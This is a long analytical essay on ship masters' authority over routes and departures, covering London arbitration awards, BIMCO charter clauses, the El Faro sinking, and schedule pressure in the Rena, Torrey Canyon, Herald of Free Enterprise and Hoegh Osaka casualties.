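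Most disputes about routes now go to private arbitration in London, and Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter publishes anonymous summaries of some awards. In 2025 it reported at least three awards about masters who left a recommended route. One of them, *London Arbitration 12/25* (2025), concerned a ship that sailed east of Madagascar against the advice of the charterers' routing company.

Another case, *London Arbitration 6/25* (2025), reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, involved a ship bound from Terneuzen in the Netherlands to Jacksonville, Florida. The charterers recommended the shorter route, north around Scotland through the Pentland Firth. The master agreed and set out, but then turned back and took the English Channel. Glover reports in *Case Summaries* that the master wanted to avoid force 9 winds and waves of more than 10 metres. The tribunal accepted that his safety concerns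 were legitimate and dismissed the charterers' claim. It also held that his initial agreement did not stop him from changing his mind. This second ruling matters when a route is presented as the default, because a master who accepts it in port may discover the problem only at sea.

In *London Arbitration 11/25* (2025), reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, the owners lost a dispute over a voyage from Qingdao, China, to Nanaimo, Canada. They wanted to change crew on the way and asked the charterers' routing company for a route past Wakayama, Japan. The company provided one but then advised a northerly course to avoid a developing storm. The master instead went through Japan's Kanmon Strait, describing it as quicker and safer. According to the law firm Lester Aldridge's *Arbitration Ruling Rejects Retrospective Weather Report in Charterparty Dispute*, the charterers estimated that this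 added about 320 miles, 1.2 days and 21 tonnes of fuel.

Six months into the dispute, the owners obtained a report from a second routing firm that supported the master's route. The arbitrator gave it no weight, since the master could not have relied on it when he chose his route. The owners had not mentioned safety when they requested a new route, and the first routing firm's report from the time showed that the storm would arrive several days after the ship had passed.

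The result looks right on those facts, because the owners had wanted a crew change all along. But the same rule applies to a master who has a real concern and does not write it down. The master needs to record the reason before or during the detour, and the main opposing record may come from the company whose advice the master has just rejected.

### A blunder can cost less than a refusal

In February 2019 the charterers of the tanker *Afra Oak*, loaded with fuel oil, ordered it to wait outside Singapore's port limits. The master illegally anchored in Indonesian territorial waters, which he considered an easier anchorage, according to IISTL's *Mercuria Energy Trading Pte v. Raphael Cotoner Investments Ltd (The Afra Oak)* (2023). The Indonesian navy held the ship for eight months, until a court convicted him.

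The charterers claimed damages because the ship had not followed their order. The arbitrators found that the master tried to comply but anchored in the wrong place "by simple oversight". On appeal, Teare (2023), in *Mercuria Energy Trading Pte v Raphael Cotoner Investments Ltd*, ruled that the owner could rely on the navigation defence. Mondaq's *Mercuria Energy Trading PTE v Raphael Cotonor Investments Ltd* explains that the judge read *The Hill Harmony* narrowly. Deciding to disobey an employment order is not by itself negligent navigation, but a mistake made while trying to obey may be, depending on the facts.

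As a result, an owner may escape liability when the master tries to follow an order and makes a negligent mistake, but must pay when the master considers the order and refuses it for reasons that arbitrators later find inadequate. The law treats the two differently because the defence exists to excuse negligence, not deliberate choices. For the master, this creates an odd incentive, because a doubtful refusal can cost the owner more than a careless attempt to comply.

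The UK P&I Club notes that owners generally receive an indemnity for the consequences of obeying employment orders, but carry the risk of a refusal they cannot justify. In the *Afra Oak* arbitration, however, the owner could not claim the indemnity because the order itself was harmless and the master's conduct had caused the loss.

### What the contract can change

Owners and charterers can agree their own rule on routing. One example is the *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006) from BIMCO, a shipping association that drafts much of the industry's standard wording. Under the clause, the ship takes the customary route unless the charterers instruct otherwise, but the master may leave it if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that it will compromise safe navigation. According to BIMCO's note, the master may also leave a route the charterers have ordered on the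 same grounds. A master who receives weather routing information is "not obliged to follow" it, but must comply with the routing service's reporting procedure.

The wording leaves the master free to ignore routing advice, but this freedom is limited. Suppose the operator in the earlier Pacific example forwards the program's northern track for the master's consideration. The master may disregard it but must then take the customary route, which is also the northern one if most ships go north. If the operator instead writes "please proceed via these waypoints", the message is arguably an instruction. In both cases the master needs safety grounds to go south.

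Speed raises similar questions. In the 1920s charterers complained about ships that kept too little steam up, and two decisions held that this was not part of the navigation and management of the ship, which surprised Lord and colleagues. In *The Pearl C* (2012), Mr Justice Popplewell applied the *Hill Harmony* approach and limited the defence to negligence, excluding deliberate decisions. The "Utmost Despatch" chapter of the textbook *Time Charters* cites that case for the rule that a master who slows down without good reason may break the promise of despatch.

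Charterers often want the ship to go slower and burn less fuel. BIMCO's 2011 slow steaming clause lets them order this in writing, subject to the master's safety duties. That condition matters because a master may need the extra speed to get clear of a storm.

Contracts can also settle which weather record prevails. Under BIMCO's *Evidence of Performance Clause 2006*, the ship's log prevails unless an independent routing service's final report, backed by official weather data, substantially contradicts it. West P&I says London arbitrators have long preferred the log to the reports of the charterer's routing company. In EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 15/23*, the tribunal rejected a routing company's analysis that departed from the contract's own weather limits. These disputes were about whether a ship performed as promised, and nobody had refused a route. Even so, arbitrators who trust the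 log over a routing company's figures would presumably give some weight to a careful entry explaining why the master turned south.

### Disputes that never start

In these cases the companies dispute money that the master does not have to pay. But the NYPE form gives charterers some influence over the master. Under clause 9 they can complain about the captain's conduct, and the owner must investigate and, "if necessary, make a change in the appointments". Under clause 10 they can put their own representative aboard, for a dollar a day, to check that the ship sails with the utmost despatch, though they seldom do so now. A judgment about hire will not show whether the master got another contract.

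Case reports are an even poorer guide to how often masters give way. If a master goes north against his or her own judgement and arrives on time, the charterer suffers no loss and nobody sues. Some refusals also go unreported because the charterer lets the matter drop, the companies split the cost, or the arbitration stays private. The UK P&I Club expected that masters would rarely disagree with the routing of an entire voyage. That may be true, but lawsuits would also be rare if masters often disagreed and kept quiet. Routing companies could study this better than courts because they know which route they advised and which the ship took, though not which the master would have preferred.

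## The loss of El Faro

When the American cargo ship *El Faro* sank in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, all 33 people aboard died. Its recorder captured 26 hours of audio from the bridge, including the master, Michael Davidson, discussing his route. The ship sailed weekly between Jacksonville, Florida, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. One company in the TOTE group owned it and another, TOTE Services, operated it. No charterer chose the route, so any commercial pressure on Davidson came from his own employer.

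The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Coast Guard both investigated. Weener (2018), an NTSB member, told Congress that the board's investigation took 26 months and produced 53 recommendations. The Coast Guard shared its evidence but reached its own conclusions. The ship's recorder picked up only voices on the bridge, so when an officer telephoned Davidson in his cabin, it captured only the officer's side of the call.

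### From Jacksonville to the hurricane

The direct route to San Juan covers about 1,100 nautical miles, mostly in the open Atlantic. The Old Bahama Channel, between the Bahamas and Cuba, adds about 160 miles but gives better shelter from storm waves. Davidson had taken it a month earlier to avoid Tropical Storm Erika. According to the US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), an off-duty second mate texted him on 29 September to ask how he would avoid Joaquin. Davidson replied that he would take the direct route, and the mate reminded him of the alternatives. The ship left at 8:06 pm, about an hour after its usual time. Forecasters had begun only that afternoon to warn that Joaquin could reach the Bahamas as a hurricane.

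Soon after 6 am on 30 September, Davidson and the chief mate changed course slightly to the south. According to the NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, they thought a bigger change unwarranted "for a 40-knot wind". That afternoon a Coast Guard aircraft broadcast a hurricane warning. Davidson said "Wow" but kept his course, although the ship was still close to a channel that led back to sheltered water. At about 7 pm he and the chief mate moved the course south again, to pass between the islands of San Salvador and Rum Cay. The chief mate suggested a course even further south, but Davidson thought this unnecessary. He left the bridge at about 8 pm.

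At 11:05 pm the third mate telephoned Davidson to say that a new forecast had the hurricane moving towards their track, and that he might want to look at it. At 11:13 the mate called again after plotting the storm's position. He said that by 4 am the ship would be 22 miles from the centre, with winds of 100 and gusts of 120, and suggested turning south at 2 am. Davidson did not change course or come to the bridge. The third mate told the seaman on watch that Davidson expected to be southwest of the storm, with the wind from the north. The mate trusted him, but added that passing so close to such winds "doesn't even sound right".

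The second mate took over at midnight and worked out a route south to the Old Bahama Channel. At 1:20 am, after hearing on the radio that Joaquin had reached category 3, she called Davidson and proposed turning at 2 am. They spoke for just over two minutes. "He said to run it," she told the seaman, meaning the route from the evening before. Four minutes after making the call, she began the turn towards San Juan.

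Davidson returned at 4:09 am and said there was "nothing bad about this ride". But the wind was already making the ship lean to starboard, and at 5:43 he learned that water was entering a hold. At 5:54 he turned the ship so that it leaned to port and the crew could close an open hatch. The lean to port probably let air into the pump that supplied oil to the engine, which shut down at about 6 am. The ship then drifted side-on to the waves, and more water came in through the ventilation openings.

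At 7:07 Davidson got through to the company's designated person ashore. He ordered the crew to abandon ship at 7:29, and the recording ends ten minutes later.

### An old picture and a new text

Davidson relied mainly on the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a weather program that drew the storm's forecast track and the ship's planned route on the same chart. Users could add layers for wind, swell and air pressure, and see how the weather would affect a ship on different routes. The supplier also sold a service that advised ships how to avoid bad weather, but TOTE did not subscribe to it, so Davidson had weather information from BVS but no recommended route.

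The storm track in BVS came from the US National Hurricane Center and was typically six hours old by the time the supplier emailed the file. The files went to Davidson's account, and he had to download them and forward them to the bridge, which added another delay. The supplier could also send an updated track, usually within an hour of each new advisory from the centre, but nobody had switched this option on. The NTSB matched several of his downloads to the centre's advisories:

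| Davidson downloaded the file | Time of the matching advisory | Age of the storm information |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 6:08 am | 29 September, 4:51 pm | about 13 hours |
| 30 September, 5:47 pm | 30 September, 10:56 am | about 7 hours |
| 1 October, 4:45 am | 30 September, 4:54 pm | about 12 hours |
| 1 October, 6:09 am | 30 September, 10:53 pm | about 7 hours |

The first file was unusually old because the supplier had mistakenly repeated the previous storm track. The third file had been available since 11:04 pm, when Davidson was in his cabin.

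The bridge had fresher information from a satellite receiver called Sat-C, which printed the centre's advisories as text with little delay. When Davidson and the chief mate chose their second change of course, the BVS track was eight hours old, and a newer advisory had reached the bridge about two hours earlier. The crew also had satellite television and radio. The master of a sister ship, *El Yunque*, emailed Davidson that he had recorded a 100-knot gust while passing the storm, though investigators could not confirm this.

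A text advisory lists positions, wind speeds and times. To learn how close the storm will come, an officer has to plot its positions on a chart and compare them with the ship's planned track. The third mate needed eight minutes between his two calls to do this. In the first call, he also gave the wind speed in miles per hour when the advisory gave it in knots, which made the wind sound weaker than it was. BVS displayed the storm's track and the ship's together, so an officer could compare them at a glance, but the age of the storm track was easy to miss. Even the file with the repeated track contained current wind and wave information.

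The US Coast Guard concluded that Davidson and his officers did not know about the built-in delay or the repeated track. TOTE had never formally trained the crew to use BVS, according to the NTSB. Just after 5 am Davidson compared the two sources, one about 12 hours older than the other, and complained of "conflicting reports" about the storm's centre.

The forecasts were wrong, so up-to-date files would not have removed the danger. A forecaster testified that the one-day forecast for 8 am on 1 October put the storm 62 miles from its true position, which was roughly an average error. It also put the winds 30 knots too low. Davidson planned to pass about 65 nautical miles from the storm, so an average error could use up almost his whole margin.

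A wind gauge would have helped the officers judge where the hurricane's centre was, because the winds circle it. The ship's gauge had been out of order for months. TOTE's port engineer testified that the master could have requested a repair, and the Coast Guard found no sign that anyone aboard had requested one.

### "Understood and authorized"

Early in the afternoon of 30 September, Davidson emailed TOTE's managers that he would pass south of the storm. He added a "Question", quoted by FreightWaves, about taking the Old Bahama Channel on the way home, and said he would wait for a reply before making a final decision. At 4:09 pm the director of ship management, Fisker-Andersen, answered that the diversion request was "understood and authorized".

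At a Coast Guard hearing the following February, TOTE Services executive Philip Morrell testified that the captain had "total responsibility" for safety and the route, according to Insurance Journal (2016). News4Jax's *What to expect from El Faro hearings* reported that Davidson did not need permission and that Morrell described the exchange as "more or less a one-way conversation". Morrell considered the email a courtesy, the Portland Press Herald reported. Fisker-Andersen said he regretted the word "authorized", according to Splash247's *E-mails cause objection, anger and regret on day four of El Faro hearing*.

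The emails do not show that TOTE chose or approved the route that led to the sinking. In his email, Davidson asked about the voyage home and described the outward plan as already decided. He changed course twice on the way out without asking anyone, so he clearly felt free to make small changes.

The longer detour added 160 miles, which takes eight hours at 20 knots, and TOTE counted a ship as on time only if it arrived within a two-hour window. Davidson may have been asking only about the timetable. Company witnesses testified that they wanted notice of detours so they could warn customers, tugs and dockworkers. But someone who is only giving notice doesn't need to wait for a reply, and Fisker-Andersen answered as if the decision were partly his. Whatever company policy said, both men wrote as though a detour of this size needed the company's approval. A master used to such exchanges might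 hesitate to order a detour at 1 am, but the emails cannot show whether Davidson hesitated.

Before a reorganisation that began in 2013, TOTE was much more involved in its masters' routes, and managers with experience as deck officers helped masters plan for storms. One manager recalled telling a master who would not share his plans that he could be replaced within two hours. That was heavy-handed, but it meant someone ashore was looking at the weather. By 2015 a TOTE executive could say that nobody in the company "formally provides oversight for nautical" matters.

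During Erika, the safety manager, who was also the designated person ashore, asked Davidson for detailed plans and daily updates. During Joaquin, the manager was away and had not handed over his duties. Bangor Daily News' *Shipping official blames captain for putting El Faro in harm's way* (2016) reports that an investigator asked why the ship and office had exchanged relatively few emails on this voyage, when earlier hurricanes had produced thousands. Morrell said he did not know. Davidson did have independence, but it also meant that nobody ashore was tracking his ship's position relative to the hurricane.

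### What the investigations found

According to the NTSB's finding of probable cause, quoted by Schuler (2018) in *NTSB Releases El Faro Investigation Final Report*, the captain did too little to avoid the hurricane, did not use the most current weather information, and gathered the crew too late. The contributing factors include TOTE's inadequate oversight and safety management system, and poor bridge resource management, in which officers are supposed to pool information and question one another's decisions, including the captain's.

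The two agencies largely agree on bridge teamwork. The NTSB thought that suggestions from two officers should at least have brought Davidson back to the bridge. It also thought the officers deferred to him too much and TOTE had not implemented bridge resource management. The US Coast Guard concluded that Davidson failed to carry out his duties between 8 pm and 4 am. A lawyer for his widow disputed the NTSB's criticism of his teamwork and argued that no single cause sank the ship, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB's El Faro findings emphasize captain's errors as risk increased*.

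In principle the officers could have taken their concerns to the designated person ashore, but they needed the master's permission to use the satellite phone, and he could read their emails before sending them. A former crew member also testified that people were reluctant to contact the designated person for fear of retaliation.

The US Coast Guard concluded that TOTE failed to give its ships nautical support from shore or to identify heavy weather as a risk in its safety management system. The NTSB found that the company's "weak safety culture" contributed to the sinking.

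Neither agency formally found that schedule pressure caused the accident. The Coast Guard recorded that officers received no bonus for punctuality, but also that TOTE advertised its punctuality to customers and paid extra labour costs when ships were late. The Coast Guard listed twelve factors that contributed to the ship's approach to the hurricane, and none mentions the schedule. Professional Mariner reported that NTSB investigators suggested TOTE had put "implicit pressure" on Davidson. The magazine's summary carries less weight than the NTSB's formal statement of cause, which does not mention such pressure.

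The evidence about Davidson's job is more striking. In May 2015 TOTE passed him over for command of one of its new ships, and an internal email mentioned "dwindling confidence in his abilities as a leader overall". After a second interview, the company decided to give him a ship, but dropped the plan when two managers raised concerns. The Coast Guard could not establish whether anyone told him. A week before the sinking, he wrote to a relative that he did not know whether he would get one of the new ships. At about 7 pm on 30 September, around the time of the second course change, the chief mate said he was in line for "the choppin' block", and Davidson replied, "Same here."

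The NTSB considered whether this had made Davidson more willing to take risks. If he thought this voyage would help decide whether he got the job, that might have affected his decisions. But whether it gave him a motive to keep to the schedule "cannot be determined", according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Final Report on the El Faro Tragedy*. The Coast Guard concluded only that anxiety, fatigue and the ship's motion had together impaired the crew's decisions.

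### Misjudgement or pressure

One reading of this evidence is that Davidson was free to take another route but misjudged the storm. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, favoured something like this, saying that Davidson had a "mental model" of where the hurricane would be and thought the ship would be all right. This reading explains much of what happened overnight. The reason Davidson gave the third mate was the storm's position, not the timetable. He slept and came back apparently unworried. At 4:24 am, with the air pressure falling, he told the chief mate that they would not be going through the eye. Going up to the bridge to check a forecast would not have delayed TOTE's ship or used more fuel, so commercial pressure does not readily explain why he stayed below.

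The other reading is that worry about his job had narrowed Davidson's choices. That could explain why he preferred small course changes to a long detour, and why he asked about the detour home. His wife told the NTSB that he had lost his previous command after ordering two tugs to move a ship, because the company was unhappy with the bill. TOTE's crewing manager, however, testified that Davidson had told her he resigned. If his wife was right, he had already learned that he could lose his job over a decision that cost the company money.

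But most of this evidence shows that he had a motive, not that he acted on it. He believed the small changes of course would take him clear of the storm, so misjudgement can also explain them. In late August, when his prospects were also uncertain, he had taken the long detour around Erika. An anonymous contributor to *The El Faro and Commercial Pressure*, a mariners' forum discussion, claims that the detour got him into trouble with TOTE. The Coast Guard describes two warnings that managers proposed to give him in 2015, but neither concerned a detour. One was over late steel repairs and the other over a chief mate who slept on watch.

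Misjudgement seems to explain Davidson's decisions that night better than pressure over his job does. That pressure may have contributed, and his side of the telephone calls might have helped settle the question. The evidence is much stronger that TOTE limited him in another way, by leaving him without BVS training or anyone ashore to question his plan. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had every right to decide but was unlikely to be well informed.

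The model does not quite fit the accident. An uninformed boss in the model accepts the adviser's proposal, whereas Davidson rejected the advice of two officers who had newer information than he had. His authority on the bridge was intact, which was part of the problem. The rules on overriding authority protect a master's judgement from company interference, but they don't help a mate who thinks the master is wrong.

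### What followed

The Coast Guard's board made 31 safety recommendations, and the NTSB issued ten early ones before its final 53. Many concerned equipment, such as enclosed lifeboats and personal locator beacons. The NTSB also asked for regular training in meteorology and bridge resource management for all deck officers, better distribution of storm forecasts, and working weather instruments on TOTE's ships. It wanted TOTE to improve its support for ships from shore and have outsiders audit its safety management system.

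Two of the Coast Guard board's proposals would affect who can challenge a route. One is an anonymous channel through which crew at sea could report urgent dangers to the designated person or the Coast Guard. The second mate might have used it at 1:30 am if she had been willing to bypass the master. The other would require ships to send records ashore electronically, including significant changes of route. This could help someone ashore notice a ship heading for a hurricane, but it would also make it easier to question a master about every detour. None of the 31 recommendations would protect the career of a master who took the longer route.

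The Coast Guard sought civil rather than criminal penalties against TOTE, according to Claims Journal (2017). The possible violations in the Coast Guard's report concerned officers' rest hours, safety training for contractors aboard, and repairs that the company had not reported. TOTE promised to study both agencies' findings carefully. The Save Our Seas Act became US law in October 2018. Its maritime safety section, named after Frank Hamm, an able seaman who died on *El Faro*, took up several of the Coast Guard board's proposals, including those on voyage recorders and on beacons for marking what searchers find in the water.

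## Other casualties shaped by schedules

The investigators of *El Faro* could not determine whether the master kept to the timetable because he was worried about his job. The schedule's role is easier to trace in four other casualties. *Rena* and *Torrey Canyon* were trying to catch a tide. *Herald of Free Enterprise* had just left a terminal where managers had asked in writing for early departures. *Hoegh Osaka* had also just left port, before anyone aboard had worked out whether it was stable.

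### One minute at Astrolabe Reef

The container ship *Rena* left Napier, New Zealand, for Tauranga on the morning of 4 October 2011. The Mediterranean Shipping Company had it on time charter, and CIEL Shipmanagement managed it. The master told the charterer that he would reach Tauranga's pilot station at 3 am. According to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Container ship MV Rena grounding on Astrolabe Reef, 5 October 2011* (2014), he and the second mate had based the estimate on a speed of 17 knots and had not allowed for the currents, which normally run against a ship on that passage.

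The master learned about the currents from notes on the chart after he had sailed. He could have sent the charterer a later arrival time, but he tried to make up the lost time. He shortened the course around a peninsula, told the second mate to pass inside the new course, and let the mate stray to either side of the planned track in search of weaker currents. He set no limit on how far the mate could stray, and at one point the ship was just over 5 nautical miles inshore of its track.

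At 12:15 am Tauranga's harbour controllers radioed that the master's estimated arrival time, 3 am, was also the latest time a pilot could board, because the tide limited when ships could use the entrance channel. They asked the ship to make its best speed.

The plan was to pass two miles north of Astrolabe Reef, but the second mate decided to reduce the distance to one mile. He can be heard on the bridge recording repeatedly calculating the time and distance left to the pilot station. He telephoned the master, who agreed to a shorter course. The second mate altered the heading gradually over about half an hour, went 5 degrees too far, and did not allow for the ship's drift to the south. By 1:50 am the ship was heading straight for the reef.

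The master came to the bridge two minutes later and took over without studying the chart. A seaman came to plot the 2 am position, found the two officers leaning over the chart and did not want to interrupt. At 2:14 the ship hit the reef at 17 knots. The ship later broke in two and spilled about 200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

The shortcut would have saved about one minute, and the Commission estimated that *Rena* would still have missed the 3 am limit once it slowed down for the pilot. The next high water at Tauranga was at 2:32 that afternoon, so missing the tide would probably have meant waiting about half a day.

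The charterer told the Commission that nobody pressed the master to make the early tide, and that it only needed to know which tide to expect so that it could book dockworkers. The charterer had an interest in saying this, but the master confirmed it, and his word counts for more because blaming a customer might have helped him. His statement is not conclusive, since he may also have hoped to work again. The Commission's explanation is that the master miscalculated and then put pressure on himself and his officers to meet the result. Nobody had interfered with his decisions, so there was no breach of regulation V/34-1.

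It is less clear why he treated his own estimate as binding. *Rena* had already lost about 13 hours at Napier, where it had to leave the berth for a ship with a priority booking, and he may have been reluctant to report another delay, though that is speculation. The second mate's position is easier to understand, because his captain wanted to arrive by 3 am and had spent the day cutting corners, and the harbour controllers were asking for speed.

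The schedule may also have left the officers short of sleep. The ship had called at five New Zealand ports in six days, and the master had been on duty on each of the previous three nights. But he reportedly slept for about 11 hours in the day before the grounding, and the Commission said only that both men were probably at least mildly affected by fatigue.

### A tide or a week's wait

Missing the tide would have been much worse for *Torrey Canyon*. In March 1967 the tanker was carrying almost 120,000 tons of crude oil to Milford Haven in Wales, on charter to BP. It lay so deep in the water that it had to enter the harbour by 11 pm on 18 March or wait about a week for another tide that was high enough.

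Accounts differ on where the deadline came from. The Australian judge Rares (2017), in *Ships that Changed the Law*, writes that the master, Pastrengo Rugiati, calculated it himself. Professional Mariner's *Torrey Canyon alerted the world to the dangers that lay ahead* says that when Rugiati called from near the Canary Islands, the ship's agent told him he had to arrive by then. The second version sounds more like pressure from shore, but any agent would have had to tell him about the tide.

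Rugiati had set a course to pass west of the Isles of Scilly, off the tip of Cornwall. During the night currents pushed the ship east and the chief officer altered course, so by morning it was on course to pass east of them. Rugiati could have gone back around the islands but chose to carry on through the channel between them and the Seven Stones reef. Fishing boats delayed a turn he had planned, and when he finally ordered a hard turn, the ship did not respond because the autopilot was still on. It hit the reef at about 8:50 am. According to Professional Mariner, he had slept only three hours.

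The same article puts the earliest possible arrival at 5 pm, six hours before the deadline. At 17 knots, a ship covers about 100 miles in six hours, far more than a detour around a small group of islands should need. Rugiati may have wanted some of that time to prepare such a deep ship for the harbour, but going west probably would not have made him miss the tide. So on both ships, the officers took a risk to save time without a good estimate of whether the time saved would matter.

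*Torrey Canyon* flew the Liberian flag, and the Liberian Board of Investigation (1967) issued its report just over six weeks after the stranding. According to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, the board attributed the accident solely to the master's negligence. NZPA-Reuter's *Captain Blamed* reported at the time that the board recommended revoking his licence. The board considered his decisive mistake to be taking the channel by the reef when there was a wider one to the west.

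Oudet, in *The Torrey Canyon Commission of Inquiry*, complained that this did little to explain why a ship had stranded in apparently ideal conditions. The Ergonomics and Safety Research Institute in Loughborough, England, also criticised the officers' decisions in a later study, summarised by Professional Mariner. But it cited the ship's poor handling, a confusing autopilot lever and time pressure as well, and concluded that the officers had discarded safe alternatives because of the tide.

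### Fifteen minutes early

The clearest example of written pressure to hurry is the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. On the evening of 6 March 1987 it left Zeebrugge, Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes of leaving the harbour. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193. Mr Justice Sheen conducted the formal investigation, which reported that September.

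The seaman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who was supposed to make sure they were closed, had left the car deck for the bridge, where he also had duties at departure. The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light for them. Under the company's standing orders, he could assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody told him otherwise, and nobody reported that the doors were open.

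Sheen asked why the officer in charge of loading could not wait for the doors to close, which took less than three minutes. He found that officers always felt under pressure to leave the berth as soon as loading ended. In August 1986 the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge had written to his assistant managers that "sailing late out of Zeebrugge isn't on". He wanted full ships to leave 15 minutes early, and he told the assistants to put pressure on the first officer if he was too slow.

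The memo, addressed to shore staff, put explicit pressure on the officer loading the ship and bypassed the master. Lewry could keep his full authority over departure while people on the quay hurried the officer whose checks he relied on.

The company had also turned down requests that would have helped its masters. In 1985 one of them asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore joked that somebody was already paid to do that job. The company fitted such lights to the sister ships within days of the disaster. It also rejected a request for a faster ballast pump because it considered the price, about £25,000, prohibitive. Ships had to lower their bows to fit the Zeebrugge ramp and took a long time to level out again. Masters had also complained that ferries carried more passengers than permitted.

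Lewry was in command and could have waited at the berth until someone confirmed that the doors were shut, even though neither V/34-1 nor the ISM Code existed in 1987. Sheen found him at fault for not waiting and suspended his certificate for a year. Sheen also blamed the chief officer, the seaman and the company, whose management he considered sloppy from top to bottom.

The hurry at Zeebrugge helps explain why nobody stayed to check the doors, but the memo does not prove that haste caused the capsize. A seaman on a sister ship had also fallen asleep and left the doors open in 1983, almost three years before the memo was written. A master can refuse to sail with open doors only if he knows they are open, and the company had refused requests for the light that would have shown him.

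### A calculation begun after departure

*Hoegh Osaka* carried cars and construction machinery from Europe to the Middle East. It normally loaded at Hamburg and Bremerhaven and finished at Southampton. In December 2014 the master learned that Southampton would come first. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *The listing, flooding and grounding of Hoegh Osaka* (2016), the order was changed because of a commercial preference for loading the Southampton cargo before the end of the year. Delays on the previous voyage made that impossible, but Southampton stayed first, and the ship arrived there on 2 January.

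Nobody changed the loading plan to match. The port captain, who represented the shipping line Hoegh Autoliners ashore and planned the loading, placed the cargo as if Southampton were the last stop. This filled the upper decks and left space lower down for cargo from Germany. The ship also had little fuel in its tanks near the bottom and was due to refuel at Hamburg. All this made it top-heavy. On 3 January the port captain loaded extra cargo without telling the master or the chief officer, and the ship ended up with about 15% more cargo by weight than planned.

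Metacentric height is a common measure of a ship's stability. The larger it is, the more strongly the ship resists starting to lean. *Hoegh Osaka* needed at least 1.34 metres. The chief officer had calculated 1.46 metres from the planned cargo and told the master. The final cargo figures reached the ship at about 7:30 pm, when the pilot was boarding. As the chief officer raised the stern ramp, the ship leaned an estimated 7 degrees; one or two was normal. He pumped ballast water across to level the ship, which sailed at 8:06.

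He began the new calculation at 8:25. On the way down Southampton Water, the master telephoned to tell him that the ship did "not feel right", and he replied, "I'm working on it". He had seen that the figure was lower than expected and was preparing to take on ballast when, at 9:09, the ship turned near the Bramble Bank at 12 knots. It heeled more than 40 degrees and drifted onto the bank. Rescuers saved everyone, though one person was seriously injured.

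The investigators later repeated the calculation with the final cargo figures and the ship's reported ballast levels and got 1.29 metres, just below the minimum. If the chief officer had finished his calculation before departure, the master would therefore have had a documented reason to stay in port. The true figure was probably closer to 0.7 metres. Most of the ballast gauges were broken, and the chief officer had been estimating the tank contents and falsifying the daily records. The cargo handlers had estimated many of the cargo weights, and the chief officer's calculation did not allow for the height of the vehicles' own centres of gravity.

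The wait would have been short. The chief officer needed less than 45 minutes to enter the figures and see that something was wrong. If he had started when the figures arrived, he might have finished about ten minutes after the ship actually left, although he also had to handle the ramp and the mooring lines.

The investigators' conclusions describe a habit of sailing before the stability calculation was finished, and none mentions anyone pressing the master to sail. The chief officer had worked only on car carriers since 2009, had never had trouble with stability, and was used to this practice. Witnesses suggested that it was common throughout the car-carrier trade, for efficiency, but the Marine Accident Investigation Branch did not think it had enough evidence to recommend a new rule. Its web summary, *Listing, flooding and grounding of vehicle carrier Hoegh Osaka* (2016), does say that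 working practices must leave enough time before departure for an accurate calculation.

The ship's manager, Wallem, afterwards told its masters not to "come under any 'perceived commercial pressure'" (the inner quotation marks are Wallem's) and to make sure the ship was stable before agreeing to sail. The notice implies that Wallem thought pressure might have played a part, but it leaves the master to deal with that pressure.

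### The four masters compared

| Ship | The target and who set it | What the master could lawfully have done | What he did | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Enter Milford Haven by 11 pm; set by the tide, and either calculated by the master or passed on by the agent | Gone back to the west of the islands, or missed the tide and waited about a week | Took the channel beside the reef | The Liberian board blamed only the master; a later study added time pressure, the autopilot and the ship's handling |
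| *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987 | Leave 15 minutes early when full; set by the operations manager at Zeebrugge | Waited for confirmation that the doors were shut | Sailed on the assumption that they were | Faults by the master, two of the crew and the company at every level |
| *Rena*, 2011 | Reach the pilot by 3 am; set by the master's estimate, which matched the end of the tidal window | Reported a later arrival and waited for the next tide | Shortened the route and agreed to a late change of course | Poor planning and watchkeeping, under pressure that came from the master's own miscalculation |
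| *Hoegh Osaka*, 2015 | Leave once loading was finished; set by habit, after a commercial change in the order of ports | Stayed at the berth until the chief officer had calculated the stability | Sailed on the morning's figure | Inadequate stability that nobody had checked, in a trade where this seemed to be common |

None of these masters was overruled after trying to refuse. Lewry and the master of *Hoegh Osaka* each did not know the one fact that would have made them stop. The other two knew they were in a hurry and kept to a target they were free to give up.

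Taking the safer course would have delayed the ships by very different amounts, from about three minutes at Zeebrugge to a week at Milford Haven. Under the refusal rule used earlier, serious consequences for refusing might explain *Torrey Canyon*, but they cannot explain *Herald of Free Enterprise* unless a master expected real trouble over a three-minute delay. On that ship, and probably on *Hoegh Osaka*, the risk must have looked like zero, because ships had left in the same way many times without incident.

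The warning signs and the master's doubts also came late, when they were harder to act on. An hour earlier, at the berth in Southampton, the crew could have moved cargo or taken it off. Once the ship was under way, they could only add ballast, which can be dangerous if nobody knows how stable the ship is.

### What accident reports can establish

Accident investigators are good at working out what happened and in what order, even when the crew's records are wrong. After *Rena* hit the reef, someone plotted the ship's 2 am position too far north and changed the log to match. But the ship's recorder had saved a radar picture about every 15 seconds, and shore stations had received its tracking signal, so investigators knew where it had been. For *Hoegh Osaka*, they tested the loading computer and weighed some of the cargo. Such evidence also supports modest claims about what would have happened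 otherwise, such as the estimate that *Rena* stood to save one minute.

Companies can challenge the findings before publication. CIEL objected to the analysis of fatigue on *Rena* and to the use of port inspection statistics, and the Commission brought in more experts on both. New Zealand law keeps the Commission's reports out of nearly all court proceedings, which gives witnesses less reason to hide things. But the maritime regulator was investigating the same crew separately.

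The conclusions of the four inquiries are harder to compare than their facts because the inquiries had different aims and powers. The New Zealand commission and the British branch investigate to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. The Liberian board recommended punishing the master, and Sheen could suspend certificates. Investigators looking for the person at fault can stop once they find one, so the Liberian board's verdict, which does not mention time pressure, is weak evidence that time pressure played no part.

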